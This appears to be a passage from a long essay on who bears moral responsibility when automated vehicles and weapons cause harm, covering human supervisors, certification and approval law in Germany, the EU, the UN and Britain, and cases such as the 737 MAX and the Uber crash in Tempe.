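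Danaher himself later welcomed some of these gaps. In his 2022 paper he argues that many moral choices are tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something important and no way of balancing them is fully right. People can deny the tragedy, make the choice and live with it, or delegate the choice to someone else, who then carries the burden. Delegating the choice to a machine spares everyone that burden, but only if people resist the urge to find a human to blame afterwards.

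The argument suits a version of the van's story in which there was no room to brake and one of the two riders was going to be hurt, but not the original, in which braking would probably have saved both. When harm is unavoidable, a driver might be tormented for years over a choice that nobody could have made well, and sparing drivers that seems a real benefit. But an authority that welcomed responsibility gaps in such cases would need some way to tell them from avoidable ones, or companies could describe every bad swerve as a tragic dilemma. Someone also still decided in advance, for every van in the fleet, how to treat the two riders, and that choice remains tragic even though the person making it has time to think.

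### Taking responsibility on purpose

If no one is responsible by default, perhaps someone could volunteer to be. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for everything done in war, but think he overlooked "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. For the vans, this might be a named executive who accepts responsibility in writing before the fleet goes out.

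Sparrow's objection to blaming the commander seems to apply here too, since the executive would take the blame for choices that no executive controlled. Consent makes this less unfair, but it does not make the executive guilty, just as offering to go to prison in a child's place does not make a parent guilty of the child's crime.

Maximilian Kiener's 2022 paper *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* offers a more modest version. Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, much as they can give consent simply by saying so, but that they cannot volunteer for blame and punishment. The executive would then owe the motorcyclist an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without claiming to have steered the van. This would help with the moral accountability gap but not the culpability gap. It also depends on the executive being able to find out what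 happened, because a promise to answer does little for the motorcyclist if the executive has no answer to give.

Kiener (2025) argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, because many agents are responsible for the harm that AI causes. This fits the van rather well, since its maker, its suppliers and the company that runs it all played a part and could all have acted differently. But abundance creates its own problem. *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, which discusses robots that look after patients, describes how responsibility spread over a whole network becomes nobody's specific concern. A volunteer is therefore useful even if there is no gap, because the motorcyclist then knows whom to ask.

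### The certifier's share

The motorcyclist might also blame the authority that approved the van. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that standards agencies and regulators, among others, may have a legitimate excuse when an automated vehicle does harm. A certifier's usual excuse is that the driver, not the machine it examined, made the choice. Here the van itself makes the choice, so the authority has to find another excuse or accept some of the responsibility.

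The same two conditions, control and knowledge, apply to the authority. It had at least blunt control, because it could have refused the certificate or limited the van to streets without oncoming traffic. Its knowledge depends on what it asked and what the maker disclosed. If the maker explained in its file how the van weighs a solid line and an approaching motorcycle against a cyclist, and the authority accepted the explanation, then the authority endorsed that way of choosing and shares responsibility for the harm it can be expected to cause. The authority owes the public a justification, though it isn't necessarily to blame, since the policy may have been the best available.

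More likely, the authority never asked, because no standard required it to. An official who followed the rules faithfully hardly deserves blame for the motorcyclist's leg. The people who write the rules have a weaker excuse. Fisher and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that standards left out the operator's judgment, and anyone who could have filled that gap since then but hasn't tried could be accused of negligent ignorance. The authority has a better excuse if the maker concealed how the van chooses, or changed it in a later update. But if the authority doesn't require makers to report such updates, it is responsible for not knowing about them.

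Nobody blames a driving examiner when a competent candidate passes the test and swerves into a motorcyclist ten years later, largely because the driver is a moral agent who can answer for the swerve. An authority that approves a self-driving van has no such person to point to, so the comparison doesn't show that it is too harsh to blame certifiers for choices made on the road.

Holding the authority partly responsible does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. Burton and colleagues note that in English law a regulator's approval does not protect a manufacturer from a claim by someone its product has injured. Moral responsibility works the same way. If two people carelessly leave a gate open, neither is less careless because the other was careless too. The maker is still responsible for how the van chooses between people, and the authority is responsible for having accepted it.

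## Can a human supervisor keep responsibility in place?

An authority that would rather not answer for how a van chooses between a cyclist and a motorcyclist can require the van's owner to employ a supervisor who monitors it and can intervene. This is the most common remedy for the lack of a human operator. If the supervisor can overrule the software, a person again has some control and some knowledge, and the motorcyclist knows whom to ask. Whether the supervisor can answer for the van's choices depends on what the rules allow them to do and how well anyone can monitor a machine that is nearly always right.

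### Three kinds of supervisor

Human oversight means supervision by a person who can understand, correct or stop a system while it operates. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires it for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and parts of medicine. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

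*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system but does not require a human to be present. Article 14 would not have covered the van, because Article 2 of the act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws. The Commission must still take requirements like Article 14 into account when it writes new rules for those vehicles. Recital 24 excludes military systems altogether. For the remaining systems, legislators have postponed the duty to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

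A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG) allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a technical supervisor. The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in the safest place possible, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. If the vehicle has no manoeuvre to propose, the supervisor may specify one, but the vehicle must not carry it out if it would put anyone at risk.

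Suppose one of the vans is stuck behind a broken-down lorry on a street with a solid centre line. A human driver would look ahead and pull round, but under the German rules the van would stop, propose the manoeuvre and wait for a person to agree. If it then hit someone, an identifiable person would have assessed the situation and approved the manoeuvre. The swerve in which the motorcyclist lost a leg, however, would have been over in a second or two. In emergencies like that, the law relies on the vehicle's own accident-avoidance system, which must give human life the highest priority, and the supervisor finds out afterwards. The supervisor therefore takes over the operator's moral judgments only when there is time to wait for a person's approval.

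Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, liken the arrangement to a remote control with a kill switch, and regard the act as a cautious first step that legislators will have to revise. The industry association Bitkom has already asked legislators, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), to let a legal person, such as a company, serve as technical supervisor. This might make large fleets easier to run, but it would weaken accountability, which depends most on a particular person having looked at the data and decided. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the human supervisor is not a driver in German law but can still be liable under general tort law.

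The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this phrase is unchanged from the 2012 version. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. The official definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override but that select and engage targets without further input once activated. The directive does require controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time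 and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator.

The directive never defines "appropriate levels". In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more concrete in its draft of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It would also require enough monitoring data for them to do so, and records of how the weapon selected its targets.

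Campaigners for tighter limits on weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the NGO Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. Within a year the phrase was central to United Nations discussions, but it still has no agreed definition. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous, though "appropriate levels" is open to the same criticism.

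In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control based on an existing theory of responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. On their account, a stop button is neither necessary nor sufficient for such control. The van crossed the line even though the approaching motorcycle was a strong reason not to, and nobody had decided that it should be designed to make that trade-off. A supervisor watching on a screen would not have changed either fact.

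### One permitted action

Supervisors get bored and distracted, so designers often give them software that recommends an action or blocks dangerous ones. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how such software affects a supervisor's sense of responsibility. They recruited people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone and analysed the results of 274 of them. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound announced an emergency, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

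A simulated AI assistant greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving each participant with the same number to choose from throughout the experiment: six, four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, it left the correct action available. The researchers rigged the tenth so that every action led to a crash, because they wanted every participant to experience one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

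People with only one permitted action decided faster and more accurately than everyone else. They also felt less responsible for the crash, saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. Accuracy, speed and felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four or six actions, so two options were apparently enough to make people feel that a decision was theirs. The number of actions did not affect how responsible they thought the developer was. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible they thought the AI system was, but its results section reports a difference between the groups with one action and six.

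The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening a supervisor's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in their experiment, removing options improved accuracy only when it left the supervisor no choice. They ask whether the law should require a human supervisor at all in that case.

The gain in accuracy was almost guaranteed because it was measured only in the first nine emergencies, where the single permitted action was always right. A participant could fail only by rejecting that action or running out of time. Overall, participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. The most accurate supervisors in the study were those who followed the software's instructions, which the software could have carried out without them.

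The findings about responsibility concern how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. The researchers had rigged the tenth emergency so that nobody could save the drone. Judged by what they could control, people with six useless actions were no more responsible for the crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which look like decisions but give the supervisor no power to prevent harm. Their experiment shows how effectively such choices could make supervisors feel responsible. The participants were also novices with no real drone at stake, and their assistant made no mistakes in the first nine rounds. Professionals who had seen such an assistant block the right action might feel very differently about following it.

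### When the nearest human takes the blame

The approval of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would correct its software. A flight-control program called MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the crew. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the tail surfaces that balance the aircraft move on their own. It therefore left out specific training on MCAS, as Flying magazine explains. MCAS activated when it shouldn't have on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crews faced several alarms at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

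The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and advises regulators, criticised this part of the approval in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* in September 2019. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a particular response from pilots, but gave no clear direction on how to account for several simultaneous alerts. According to the Daily Herald, the board's director of aviation safety told reporters that nobody had evaluated the actual scenario in a simulator. The board recommended that future assessments consider every alert that might reach the pilots, and that the FAA develop better ways of checking assumptions about how pilots respond. The crews had the authority to overrule MCAS, but they lacked a clear indication of what was wrong and had little time to work it out.

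On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel, mainly to take over if the system failed. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes and, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, was streaming a television show on her phone.

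In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed to the crash because its procedures for assessing risk were inadequate, it did not oversee its drivers effectively, and it had no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg, the pedestrian, was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk, and that the state's transport department provided weak oversight. Arizona prosecutors charged only the driver. They announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years'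 probation.

The human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", the title phrase of her 2019 paper. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

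Tempe fits this description only in part. The driver's job was to watch the road, and the board's finding implies that an attentive driver could have made a difference, so it isn't unfair to blame her. But she was the only one prosecuted, which is unfair because Uber had given her a job that people do badly and had done little to make sure she was doing it. Visual Expert, a site run by a human-factors consultant, cites research in which even short periods of monitoring a highly automated car made people less vigilant and slower to react. The site calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted this and still treated the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, seems to have seen the difficulty. In remarks quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), he called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an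 organisation that had not put safety first.

In the 737 MAX case, by contrast, investigators traced the pilots' difficulties to the assumptions behind the approval, and in 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. So the nearest human does not always get the blame, at least when well-funded investigators look further. But the safety assessment had already relied on the crews to compensate for any MCAS malfunction, and no one had checked that they could.

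### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor has the control and knowledge that responsibility requires only with enough information to see what is at stake, enough time to think about it, the authority to overrule the machine, and at least one option that would make things better. The 737 MAX crews had the authority but not the information or the time. Participants in Faas and colleagues' study had no option that worked in the final emergency.

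Of the three legal forms, the German one comes closest to giving the supervisor enough time, information and authority for slow decisions. The vehicle must supply data and request approval early enough for the supervisor to respond, and the supervisor can refuse while the vehicle waits in a safe place. Article 14 covers information and authority but doesn't specify how much time the supervisor should have. The American directive requires an understandable interface but lets the military decide how much judgment a person exercises and when.

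The Tempe driver arguably had all four, but she wasn't looking. Attention is hard to secure by law, and harder when the machine works well. Suppose a remote supervisor's desk covers twelve of the vans described earlier, each driving 50,000 miles a year, and the software injures someone with a wrongful swerve once every 10 million miles. Whoever is at the desk would face such a swerve about once every 17 years. If engineers made the software ten times safer, the interval would grow to almost 170 years, and it is very hard to believe that anyone would be ready to respond. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox. People trust a more accurate system more, which makes them less likely to notice when it fails.

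Medical training does not seem to prevent automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with an AI's help, 45.5% were attributable to automation bias. Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of this bias, which is a modest remedy because a clinician can know about it and still give in to it.

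### Testing the supervisor

An approval authority could test whether supervision works before relying on it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the supervisor has had adequate training, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap and familiar, but a company could satisfy every item even if its supervisor never noticed a problem. The list could also grow without end, as auditors add items on skills, working hours or shift length.

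In an experiment, supervisors would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and chose the right decisions to overrule. This would measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but it would require money and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one setting also may not apply to another. Someone supervising vehicles has to stay vigilant for hours, while someone overseeing a hiring system may need training in moral reasoning. It is unclear whether a company should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

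The paper suggests combining the two, with an experiment wherever the checklist gives no clear result. This is sensible, but it would not have led to an experiment for the 737 MAX, because the checklist result would have seemed clear. Two qualified pilots had a procedure for a fault that Boeing took to be familiar. Where an approval depends on a person catching the machine's mistakes, as the 737 MAX's did, the authority should require the experiment.

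Even a good experiment may make supervisors look more attentive than they would be in service. Faas and colleagues' participants saw an emergency in every video and knew that another was coming. A test that fits within a working week has to include failures far more often than they happen in service, and people who expect failures look for them. A company could instead stage occasional failures during normal operation, roughly as airport security staff are shown images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens. That would test attention under realistic conditions, although a company could hardly stage the swerve on a public road.

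Some of what supervisors are supposed to protect has no agreed measure. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so a tester can't always say whether a supervisor was right to intervene. They add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best available. This matters as much for blame as for safety, because if nobody can show that supervision was ineffective, supervisors will find it hard to show that they had no real chance of preventing the harm.

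### Moving the judgment to the approval

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that people should usually exercise judgment before a weapon is used rather than at the moment of use. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for the magazine *Technology and Society*, she argues that "meaningful human control" is ill-defined and may be a distraction, and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. People would decide in advance which targets a weapon may attack and under what conditions, and would approve it only after rigorous tests showed that it performs better than humans in similar circumstances.

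She draws her evidence from cases in which people did have control. In 1994 American fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. The pilots had the authority to hold fire, but they were short of time and reliable information. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, which is why militaries already let defensive systems fire at incoming rockets on their own.

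Cummings contrasts this with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps led to the mistake, and a review failed to catch it. The pilot could not have noticed the error, but planners had chosen the target beforehand, and Cummings considers the line of accountability to them quite clear.

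Cummings's proposal has two layers. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it remains so, and the designers prove that the weapon can identify and engage such targets more reliably than humans can. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this test for fixed, well-mapped buildings. In 2019 she thought that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets fell far short of it, and that humans should keep that job until the weapons met the test.

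This is appealing because an approval panel, unlike a supervisor, has months to deliberate, can demand any information it likes and can refuse. The US directive already contains something similar alongside its phrase about human judgment. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a fresh review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks on bases or crewed vehicles and ships, where a supervisor has very little time to intervene.

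Officials who certify a weapon or a van in advance decide how it will treat a whole class of situations, without seeing any particular case, such as the one involving the motorcyclist. This makes them responsible for a policy, as the van's maker is, but it does not restore the person who would have answered for the swerve. When a decision takes only a second, nobody else would have answered for it anyway, so less is lost than it seems. For slower decisions, such as pulling round a lorry, a supervisor who can see the street can still contribute, and an authority would be unwise to give up that supervision in exchange for a better test.

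Cummings concedes that nobody had worked out how to certify such systems. Engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify an object, and did not know how to test for all its possible errors. Her standard is easier to apply to a missile than to a van. Someone has already decided what the missile should hit, so "better than a human" mostly means hitting it more reliably and sparing everyone else. For a van, that standard does not settle trade-offs like the one Koopman and Widen imagine, in which fewer people die overall but more pedestrians do.

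## What do approval rules say about moral choices?

An approval authority that has to weigh one person's safety against another's needs a rule for doing so, and until recently engineering standards offered very little guidance. Kusnirakova and Buhnova also checked whether their 14 driving standards dealt with ethics. They began with 27 documents and dropped those that were unavailable, dealt only with terminology or data formats, or had no direct bearing on automated driving. They scored the remaining 14 on five criteria. Four concerned change, such as whether a standard allows for unforeseen situations or cooperating vehicles. The fifth required a standard to discuss ethical issues explicitly or take them into account.

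ISO 21448, ISO/TR 21959, ISO/TR 4804, SAE J2945 and UL 4600 met this criterion, but only ISO/TR 21959, which covers human factors, dealt with ethics at any length. The other four seem to have met it by requiring the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO 21448 defines as risk "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Kusnirakova and Buhnova noticed no other moral content in them. The scoring also looks inconsistent, because ISO 26262 relies on the same idea but was not marked as meeting the criterion.

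ISO 21448 is still the most relevant of the fourteen to the van's swerve. Unlike ISO 26262, it covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. It explicitly defines acceptable risk in moral terms, but it doesn't specify whose moral concepts are valid or how an engineer should identify them, so two companies could build vans that treat cyclists differently, each sincerely believing that society would accept how its van behaves.

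In their review, Kusnirakova and Buhnova suspected that standards writers were waiting for regulators to take the lead. Germany had already done so in 2021 and the EU in 2022, but the review did not cover their laws. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted global rules for automated driving, and Britain published draft principles. The German and EU laws forbid vehicles from making certain choices, while the UN rules and British draft rely mainly on comparing the software with a good human driver.

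### Germany's rule on unavoidable harm

The most explicit moral rule in vehicle approval is section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which Kirchmair (2023) translates and criticises in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. It requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their relative importance and give human life the highest priority. If every option harms human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

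So a van that can avoid a child only by ramming a parked car has to ram the car, and a van that must hit one of two pedestrians may not pick the older one because of age. The rule also applies to the swerve in which the motorcyclist lost a leg. Hard braking would probably have saved both riders, so the van arguably failed the first condition, and the other two did not apply. If there had been no room to brake, the law would have barred the van from comparing the riders' ages, but it would not have determined which of them to spare.

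The wording goes back to an Ethics Commission that the German transport minister set up in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the commission, whose members included lawyers and philosophers. Its 2017 report ranks human life above animals and property and forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, or sacrificing one person to save several. Legislators adopted the ranking and the ban on distinguishing by personal characteristics, but left out the ban on offsetting.

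The commission doubted that anyone could write a general rule for a true dilemma. It reasoned that a human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, and that a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. Lawyers have long discussed such cases by asking whether the driver is to blame. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only choose whom to hit, and thought the law certainly should not punish him. Kirchmair points out that this doesn't settle what a regulator should allow. Excusing a driver who had a fraction of a second to react is very different from approving in advance what every van in a fleet will do.

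The texts agree on more than they dispute:

| Issue | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German law, 2021–22 | EU regulation, as issued in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, animals and property | Human life comes first | Human life comes first | The vehicle must minimise risks to occupants and other road users |
| Personal characteristics | No distinctions | No weighting | No weighting |
| Occupants and people outside | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Occupants get no priority | Occupants get no priority |
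| Larger and smaller groups | No offsetting, though general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Silent | Silent |

Lawyers call the German rule on occupants the "Mercedes rule". A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians, and a 2022 decree ruled this out. The rule would have made no difference to the van, which had nobody aboard.

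The EU clauses come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has been in force since September 2022. It governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles that work in a set area, run on a fixed route or park themselves. Under the regulation, the vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take account of how vulnerable the people involved are. This is in tension with the ban on personal characteristics. Riding a bicycle presumably counts as vulnerability and age as a personal characteristic, but age also affects vulnerability, since a child of seven is more easily killed than an adult.

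The EU regulation also defines unreasonable risk, using a comparison instead of society's moral concepts. Risk is unreasonable if its overall level, for occupants and other road users combined, is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. This is far easier for an authority to check. But Koopman and Widen's imagined system, which halves total deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, could pass this test. The clause on vulnerability might give the authority grounds to object, though it doesn't specify how much weight vulnerability should carry.

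Few vehicles have needed such an approval so far. According to recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, manufacturers using the EU's small-series scheme may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The recitals give reasons for lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

### The question of numbers

Kirchmair mainly criticises both laws for not specifying whether a vehicle should protect the larger group when it can't protect everyone. This leaves manufacturers a wide choice. Suppose a van cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, two pedestrians each face a 6% chance of being killed. If it swerves, one cyclist faces a 10% chance. The expected deaths are 0.12 if it stays in its lane and 0.10 if it swerves, so a van built to minimise expected deaths will swerve. A van built to minimise the greatest risk to any one person will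 stay in its lane. Both designs are meant to reduce harm, put human life first, and ignore personal characteristics, so either manufacturer could claim to comply with the German rule.

Kirchmair argues that legislators rather than companies should make such decisions. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect life, and he thinks the state needs a justification whether it requires cars to protect the larger group or forbids them to. If it requires this, it is responsible for the deaths in the smaller group, and if it forbids it, it lets people die who could have been saved. More people would also die over time if cars never changed course or chose at random.

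In Germany the main obstacle is the constitutional guarantee of human dignity, which most legal scholars read as a strict ban on offsetting lives. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on this guarantee when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. Kirchmair replies that shooting down an airliner means deliberately killing the innocent people on board, whereas a car usually compares chances of avoiding harm. He cites the European Court of Human Rights case on the Moscow theatre siege, in which the court accepted the use of a gas that endangered the hostages because they had a real chance of surviving it. He concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages, which is not true of the cyclist in the example.

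He also argues that road users share the danger, so each of them, before knowing whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group, has reason to prefer the policy that saves more people. The Ethics Commission had also considered this argument, on the condition that the programming reduced the risk to every road user equally, but it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person for several. Its experts openly disagreed about cases in which everyone involved is already in danger, though the commission found that minimising the number of victims might be permissible in those cases.

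The condition about equal risk is hard to meet. Someone who usually cycles alone will nearly always be in the smaller group, and so has much less to gain from a rule that saves the greater number than someone who usually takes the bus, who will nearly always be in the larger one. Most respondents to the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey of more than two million people, did want cars to save the greater number, but Kirchmair doesn't think a survey can settle the matter. He makes a stronger case for leaving the decision to legislators than for the rule he thinks they should adopt.

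There are reasons to leave the question open. An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 declined to prescribe solutions to dilemmas, partly because it might be difficult for a car to switch from ordinary risk reduction to a special rule for dilemmas. The group wanted the public involved in the decision. Kirchmair himself says that technology in the near future probably won't be able to predict who would suffer life-threatening injuries. But a van also has to balance several small risks against a larger one on uneventful trips, for example when it passes between a lone cyclist and a crowded bus stop. Its maker has to choose that balance whether or not it is covered by law.

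### A competent and careful driver

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, two sets of rules for automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover systems that let the driver look away from the road in some situations, as well as more highly automated ones. Both require the manufacturer to present a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, rather than relying mainly on fixed tests. The manufacturer must also manage safety, record data and report on the vehicles in use.

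Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's type approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* estimated "roughly one month", which was much too short for this regulation.

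Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. It has been on the agreement's register since the June vote, but it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Countries that voted for it must begin that process but have no deadline for finishing. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the World Forum. Session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) record that the United States planned to publish the draft for public comment and that China was basing a more detailed national regulation on it.

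The rules' general standard is that an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They leave manufacturers to work out what such a driver would do. Under an amendment to the draft guidance, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this standard and how they allow for national differences. They may use several methods, none of which is presumed to be better than the others.

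One method is to compare the software with a reference driver, a model of how a good driver would react. According to one response to a government call for evidence, British courts treat 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a driver to perceive a hazard and respond. A vehicle at 30 mph covers about 21 metres in that time, so a reference driver with this reaction time would hit a cyclist who wobbled out 15 metres ahead before starting to brake. An automated van that starts braking after half a second would pass the comparison. But this model covers only braking. To judge whether the van should swerve, its maker would also have to decide whether a careful driver would cross a solid line, and how close an oncoming motorcycle would have to be before that driver stayed in lane.

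The other method is to list the behaviours expected of a good driver and check whether the software shows them. The Dutch approval authority is considering this for lane-keeping systems, using as its model a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use for human candidates. This method brings the approval of software closer to the licensing of people, as Fisher and colleagues recommended.

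The guidance is unfinished, and it explains the rules without adding obligations. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That is about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect, so the first manufacturers to apply may have to justify their idea of a careful driver with only a draft to guide them.

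Definitions can also determine whose interests count. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the rules' definition of "other road user" should include animals. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the experts thought the draft already treated animals as relevant, since it lists their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. They postponed the proposal to a meeting in July, after the vote. Listing how dogs behave does not settle how hard a car that recognises one should brake when another car is close behind.

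### Britain's ten draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and to consider it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The draft appeared in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

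1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone in Great Britain
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
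10. suit the territory where they operate.

Under the sixth principle, a vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which is the most direct answer so far to a system that saves lives overall at pedestrians' expense. The department had proposed a principle of equality and fairness in 2025, and 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered that question supported it. The draft doesn't define when an increase becomes disproportionate. Doubling pedestrian deaths would surely be disproportionate, but an authority might have to argue about a 5% rise while all other deaths fell by half.

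The draft also does not rank the principles. A van that crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through may serve the eighth principle but go against the first. In the motorcyclist's case, the first principle counts against the swerve, while the third calls for timely action to avoid or minimise harm. The list has no equivalent of the pilot's power to break a flight rule in an emergency. The minister can weigh the principles against one another when approving a vehicle, but its maker has to decide how the vehicle will resolve conflicts between them on the road.

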